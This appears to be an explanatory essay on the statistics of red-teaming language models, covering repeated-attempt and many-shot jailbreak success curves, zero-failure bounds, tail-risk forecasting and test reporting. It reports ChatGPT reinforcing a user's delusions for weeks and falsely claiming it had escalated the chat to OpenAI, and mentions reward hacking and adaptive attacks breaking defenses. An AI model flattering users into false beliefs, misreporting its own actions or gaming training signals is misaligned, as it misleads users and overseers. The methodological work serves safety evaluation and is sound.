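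A defense's apparent value can depend heavily on whether it is measured by the attacker's success rate or by the number of attempts needed. The safeguards on Opus 4.6 lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which looks modest in percentage points. But if the share of cases the attacker has not yet broken follows a power law between the two data points without safeguards, the attacker would reach 57% without safeguards after about 13 attempts. The safeguards would then multiply the attempts needed for the same result by roughly 15. This is a rough estimate because it relies on only two points.

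The setting matters even more. Opus 4.6 failed most of the time when operating a computer but never when coding, so an attack success rate averaged across the two tasks would not describe its behavior in either.

The newer models appear far more resistant, and Opus 5 also had no failures across 129 browser scenarios. But the drop from 33.6% after 10 attempts to 5.5% after 15 may partly reflect a change of test, because Gray Swan, a security company, runs more than one. Only one figure has been published for each newer model, so it is also unclear how much attackers' success rate rises with more attempts. If they succeed 2% of the time within 15 attempts, they would succeed about 13% of the time within 100 if every case carries the same small risk, but still only 2% if one case in 50 is easy and the rest are impossible.

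### One user's million words

The best-documented failure of honesty in ordinary use, with no attacker involved, occurred in 2025. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. At more than a million words, they are far longer than the longest pushback experiments, which ran for 25 turns.

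OpenAI stated in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and this case is consistent with that. But ChatGPT probably couldn't take a million words into account at once, so the total overstates how much context was behind any single reply. Time, repetition and the user's conviction also increased together, so their effects can't be distinguished from one transcript.

ChatGPT told one of its clearest falsehoods at the end, when Brooks had realized what was happening and wanted to report it. It said it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI. When Brooks asked whether that was true, it said yes and added that it had also raised an alert manually. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can do neither.

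Brooks was questioning the false claim rather than insisting on it, so this failure differs from the collapses that SPINE measured. It may not have depended on the length of the conversation either. Adler describes another distressed user who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. If ChatGPT would have made the same promise in the first reply of a new conversation, length had nothing to do with this failure. Asking the same question in a few hundred new conversations would have shown whether it did.

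The case proves that a failure this serious and prolonged can happen. It doesn't show how often, since it became public because it went badly. With enough users, a transcript like this one would eventually appear whether one long conversation in ten went this way or one in a million.

Estimating how often models fail in long conversations requires a sample chosen without regard to how the conversations ended. OpenAI may already be able to make this estimate, since Adler found that the company's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. It could run those tools on a random sample of long conversations and plot the share of replies flagged at each point. It would need to follow the same conversations from beginning to end, because people who talk to a chatbot for a month probably differ from those who leave after five minutes. Comparing long conversations with short ones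 would mix the effect of length with those differences.

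## What the shape of the curve means for red-teaming coverage

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures before anyone else does. A red team can try only some attacks, requests and levels of pressure, and its coverage is the range of these that we can learn about from its results. A test that finds no failures is the hardest to interpret, because the model may be safe or the test may have been too mild.

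### What zero failures can rule out

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the p at which that probability drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero failures in 100 tests therefore puts the limit at about 3%, and zero in 1,000 puts it at about 0.3%. The limit applies only to the dose, the attack and the kind of request in the test.

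In Tang and colleagues' pushback experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on none of 100 stereotype questions by turn 5. A five-turn test would have given a collapse rate of 0%, with an upper limit of about 3%. That would have been correct for five turns, but by turn 25 the model had collapsed on 20 of the questions (95% interval 13% to 29%).

The short test would have underestimated failures by turn 25 even if its results had been extrapolated at a constant risk per challenge, because the risk rose after turn 5. Turn 5 comes after four challenges and turn 25 after 24, so at constant risk, an upper limit of 3% at turn 5 grows to only 16% by turn 25.

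*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to public benchmarks. If a model fails on none of AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1%, about 3,000 if it is 0.1% and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%. Current benchmarks can therefore detect common failures but are far too small to detect rare ones reliably.

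A skilled attack can provide much more evidence per test than a benchmark prompt. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team's campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model in one campaign, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to match that, if an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000. But if the team also breaks acceptable models 85% of the time, a failed campaign lowers the odds by only a third. Red-teaming is therefore most informative at a level of pressure where unsafe and acceptable models behave very differently, since neither fails at lower pressure and both fail at higher pressure.

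The 3/n rule also requires independent tests, and prompts written from the same template tend to fail together. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction treats 520 prompts as about 153 independent ones. This raises the upper limit from 0.57% to roughly 2%. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one test rather than 100. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the limit becomes 3/(0.8n), or 3.75% for 100 tests in which it finds none.

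### Three curves and their warning signs

Whether a mild test gives warning of a harsher one depends on how the requests fail. The table compares three imaginary models, each tested on 100 harmful requests with increasing numbers of demonstrations:

- With a steady rise, every request has the same chance of failing, which is d/(64 + d) at d demonstrations.
- With a shared late threshold, every request is safe up to about 100 demonstrations and fails beyond that.
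- With widely spread thresholds, each request has its own fixed threshold, and the spread produces the same population curve as the steady rise.

| Test | Failures, steady rise | Failures, shared late threshold | Failures, widely spread thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 demonstrations | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 16 demonstrations | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 64 demonstrations | 50 | 0 | 50 |
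| 256 demonstrations | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 16 demonstrations, ten tries per request | 89 | 0 | 20 |

If the rise is steady, low-dose tests can predict high-dose failure, though not precisely. Even if a tester knew that the curve was logistic, trying 100 requests at 4 demonstrations and another 100 at 16 would leave a 95% interval of about 30% to 97% for the failure rate at 256 demonstrations. Tests at doses where 10% to 90% of requests fail would narrow that interval much faster than more low-dose tests would, because they determine both the midpoint and the slope of the curve.

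Failure counts at low doses can't predict a shared threshold that lies at a higher dose. Ten thousand tests without a failure at 16 demonstrations would lower the upper limit on the failure rate at that dose to 0.03%, but would not constrain the rate at 256. Log-probabilities might show the threshold approaching, as they did in the many-shot experiments, but only to testers who have access to them. Other testers should start at the highest dose an attacker could plausibly apply, then test lower doses to locate the threshold. For example, if a model fails at 256 demonstrations but not at 1, they could test 16, then 64, then 128. If it fails only at 128, the threshold lies between 64 and 128.

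Widely spread thresholds look the same as a steady rise until the tester repeats the requests, as in the last row of the table. If the thresholds are fixed, low-dose tests identify the weakest requests but give no direct information about the others. They predict the population curve only if the thresholds are spread in the same way at higher doses, so they would miss a cluster of dangerous requests that all fail at around 200 demonstrations. Once a few repeats have shown that the thresholds are fixed, the tester should use the remaining budget to test more requests, covering every category of harm at every dose.

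### Choosing doses

Equally spaced doses cover a wide range poorly. Eight doses spaced 32 demonstrations apart would run from 32 to 256 and miss everything that happens below 32. Multiplying the dose by a fixed factor each time instead spaces the tests evenly on a logarithmic scale.

*Simple, robust and near optimal designs* (Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider, 2026) recommends eight doses, each about 2.7 times the one before, centered on the best guess of the midpoint. For a guess of 32 demonstrations, these would be about 1, 3, 7, 19, 53, 143, 390 and 1,060. The design also includes a zero-dose control and the highest feasible dose, each with more observations than any dose in between. For a language model, these two extremes would show how often it fails without pressure and whether the failure rate levels off below 100%. The recommendation comes from laboratory work such as cell cultures,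 so the best way to divide yes/no tests among the doses may be somewhat different.

A design tuned to one precise guess can waste many tests. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider describe a four-dose design that is ideal if the guess is right. If the true midpoint is 6.4 times the guessed midpoint and the true slope is 1.6 times the guessed slope, the design needs more than three times as many observations as the best design for that curve. A grid can also be too narrow. *Optimal experimental designs for dose–response studies with continuous endpoints* discusses a cell-toxicity guideline with eight doses. Adjacent doses differ by a factor of only 1.47, so the grid spans about a fifteenfold range. With a slope of 1, failure rises from 10% to 90% over an 81-fold range.

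Adaptive placement uses each result to choose the next dose. The OECD's *Test Guideline No. 425* (2022) describes such a procedure for finding an LD50 with few animals. The laboratory gives the first animal a dose one step below its best guess of the LD50. If the animal survives, the next dose is multiplied by 3.2, and if it dies, the next dose is divided by 3.2. The doses soon move back and forth around the LD50, and testing usually ends about four animals after the first change of direction. Laboratories start low because the estimate is biased toward the starting dose, and they take larger steps when they expect the dose-response curve to have a gentle slope.

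A tester could find the midpoint for a harmful request in the same way, but the dose for a lower failure rate is more useful because few developers would release a model that fails half the time at a plausible dose. If the tester lowers the dose after any failure and raises it only after 14 clean runs in a row, the tests gather around the dose at which about 5% of runs fail, because the chance of 14 clean runs there is 0.95¹⁴, or roughly one-half. This takes many more runs than finding the midpoint and still gives little information about the slope.

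Testers can use earlier results to choose the next request as well as the next dose. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that choosing requests this way cut the number of test items by a factor of roughly 100 on benchmarks whose items vary widely in how well they distinguish models. The savings were smaller on more uniform benchmarks. But requests chosen this way are not a random sample, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply directly.

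Some requests do not fail within the range of the test, so their thresholds are censored. The OECD guideline handles this with a limit test. If at least three of five animals survive 2,000 milligrams per kilogram, the laboratory reports that the LD50 is above 2,000 and gives no estimate.

An average collapse turn can mislead when many conversations reach the end of the test without collapsing, which statisticians call censoring. Tang and colleagues report an average of 22.6 for GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes, but they count the 80 conversations that never collapsed as if they had ended at turn 25. The 20 that did collapse lasted 13 turns on average. The reported average therefore mostly reflects the length of the test, and we know only that the median is above 25.

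### Reading the curve where nobody tested

A tester can use a fitted curve to estimate the failure rate at an untested dose. The choice of formula has little effect on the estimate near the midpoint but a large effect at the ends. Two common choices are the logistic curve and the probit curve, which assumes that thresholds are normally distributed on the logarithmic dose scale. If half the requests fail at 64 demonstrations and 90% fail at 256, both curves can pass through those two points.

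| Demonstrations | Logistic curve | Probit curve |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 90% | 90% |
| 128 | 75% | 74% |
| 64 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.137% | 0.006% |

Here the failure rate is 50% at 64 demonstrations and 90% at 256, so it rises from 50% to 90% when the number of demonstrations quadruples. A single demonstration is three such factors of four below the midpoint. In a million conversations with one demonstration each, the logistic curve predicts about 1,370 failures, about 23 times as many as the 60 or so predicted by the probit curve.

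The logistic and probit curves are easier to tell apart at one demonstration than near the midpoint. In about 2,200 tests there, the logistic curve predicts three failures, while none is the most likely result under the probit curve. At 128 demonstrations, near the midpoint, the curves differ by about one percentage point, which would take several thousand tests to detect.

A red team that attacks hard enough to see many failures has to extrapolate downward to estimate how often the model will fail under light pressure, while one that attacks gently has to extrapolate upward to estimate how many requests the model will still withstand under heavy pressure. The two curves' predictions differ just as much in either direction.

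### From a thousand queries to a deployment

A deployed model may also fail simply because it receives far more queries than any test includes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how the risk from the worst query changes with the number of queries. Their method works even if the test contains no failures, because it starts from each query's probability of producing a bad answer, however small.

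Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p of a bad answer into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, which extreme value theory gives some reason to expect. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it, which implies that −log p for the worst query follows a power law in the number of queries. For example, if −log p is 8 for the worst query in 10 and 4 for the worst in 100, the forecast is 2 for the worst in 1,000 and 1 for the worst in 10,000. The corresponding probabilities of a bad answer are 0.03%, 2%, 14% and 37%.

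The method was tested on Claude models from 2024, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

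These results are useful but far from precise. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were of the probability of one exact harmful text. A smaller test used sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is closer to what a developer needs, and the average error there was only a factor of about 1.5.

The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. Neither assumption fits a determined attacker. The line depends on only ten scores, so the forecast is also sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test.

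*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains that such a forecast can be too low because the tail curves away from the straight line, or because a rare kind of input appears in deployment but not in the test. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. The failure tested was mild, a reply that begins with an offensive word, but the problem would be the same for a serious one. The paper proposes training models so that their tails are easier to forecast. This worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it requires a large set of scored inputs that includes the rare kinds.

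Measuring the probability for each query takes many samples when that probability is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number needed by sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. On small open models, this matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

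Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording can change the risk by many orders of magnitude. They estimated that one harmful request had a 5-in-a-trillion chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small open model. For the riskiest of 25 paraphrases, the chance was 1.5 in 1,000. Finding no harmful answers to one wording is therefore weak evidence about another. Their forecasts for unseen queries were accurate, but they divided the paraphrases between test and deployment at random, so the test included a paraphrase of nearly every unseen query.

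For ordinary use, a developer can replay real conversations instead of extrapolating. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. Most of the predicted failure rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the signal used in training). The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

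Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, these forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better where rates changed substantially. The study's detection limit for new kinds of misbehavior was about 0.003%, as the 3/n rule gives for 100,000 conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the method loses resolution as failures become rarer. The method also covers only the pressure that users already apply, so it can't replace tests under high pressure.

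### Computing effort as a common unit

There is no natural way to convert between demonstrations, attempts and turns. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose measuring all attacks by the computing effort they use. They count the arithmetic operations performed by the target model, any model that writes the attacks, and the judge, in units of one trillion operations (TFLOPs). They plot the share of requests on which the target model has failed against the average effort spent so far.

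The table shows the effort at which half the attacks had succeeded, for 200 HarmBench requests and up to ten steps per attack. It compares Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The rows for Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, follow successive stages of general training after the base model.

| Model | Optimized strings | Prompts rewritten by another model | Fixed templates |
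|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before safety training | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |
| Tulu 3, base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after training on sample answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, after training on checkable tasks | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

Safety training raised the effort needed to break Qwen3-4B by 16% for templates and 43% for rewritten prompts. But it made the model more vulnerable to optimized strings, raising their success rate after ten steps from 36% of requests to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used natural-language attacks and so did not prepare the model for strings of odd characters. For Tulu 3, training on sample answers gave the most protection, and the later training stages undid part of it.

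Ehghaghi and colleagues record the midpoint as infinite when ten steps do not break half the requests, but this result is censored, because more steps might have broken half. The curves for rewritten prompts also crossed, with the original Qwen3-4B safer at low effort and the safety-trained version safer at high effort. A test at a single budget could therefore have favored either model.

Measuring dose in compute has a drawback, because attacking a larger model takes more compute even if the model is no harder to break. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, the midpoint for optimized strings rose 20-fold, but the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, and each step takes nearly 15 times as much compute. Most of the increase therefore comes from the extra compute per step. Some of it comes from greater resistance to the attack, since the success rate after ten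 steps fell from 99% to 73%.

The absolute values are also doubtful because, by the study's own formula, one call to its 8-billion-parameter judge takes about 32 TFLOPs, more than several of the reported midpoints. Comparisons between models of the same size are safer, but they still leave out the time of human experts, and an attacker who reuses a string found on another model needs to run the search only once.

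### New attacks are not higher doses

A serious objection to the whole approach is that attackers also invent new methods, and a curve for repeated rewording gives no information about a method nobody has tried. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which attacks tailored to each defense broke 12 published defenses more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had found almost no failures. Kaur argues mathematically that a clean result on one distribution of prompts sets no upper limit on failures under another, unless the tester can justify an assumption that links the two.

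No dose-response curve can certify a model against all attacks, but curves are still useful for comparing defenses. A developer choosing between two defenses needs to know which one withstands a higher dose of the same attack, and whether a defense only delays failure or also makes the failure rate rise more slowly. The crossing curves for Qwen3-4B show that a success rate at one dose isn't enough to determine either.

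The comparison is valid only for the attacks tested, and the ranking can reverse when the attack changes, as it does with the safety-trained Qwen3-4B. Testers therefore need a separate curve for each type of attack. Kaur also recommends reporting success rates on families of attack that the developer did not use to build the defense. A much higher success rate on these held-out attacks than on familiar ones suggests that the model has learned to recognize particular attacks rather than harmful requests. A small difference is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often attacks that haven't been invented yet would succeed.

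### What a test report should state

Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and tests. Readers need those counts, along with enough detail to know which part of the curve the test covered:

- The dose range should include the lowest and highest doses, the spacing between them and the highest dose that an attacker could realistically apply.
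- The unit should be clear for both the dose and the test. An attempt might mean a new wording or a repeat, and a test might be one answer, one prompt or a whole campaign.
- The description of the judge should define a failure and give the judge's error rates, preferably at low and high doses separately.
- The stopping rule should state when each test ended, whether the testers fixed that rule in advance and how many cases had still not failed.
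- The uncertainty should include an interval at every dose, with an allowance for related prompts. For any forecast outside the tested range, the report should name the formula and show what a reasonable alternative would predict.

Unclear units can make a result impossible to use. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response judged harmful on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five answers per prompt but counted only prompts, so readers can't work out how often a single answer was harmful, which is the rate a user would experience.

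Claude Sonnet 5 played a persistent user in 100 conversations with GPT-5.6 Terra, one for each stereotype question. Each conversation ended at the first collapse or after turn 25. None had collapsed by turn 5 (95% upper limit 3%), and 20 had collapsed by turn 25 (95% interval 13% to 29%). The other 80 were censored at that point. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, and a person agreed with 90% of its verdicts in a sample of 50 stereotype replies from across the models. The test puts no upper limit on how often GPT-5.6 Terra would collapse after turn 25 or with a different kind of user.
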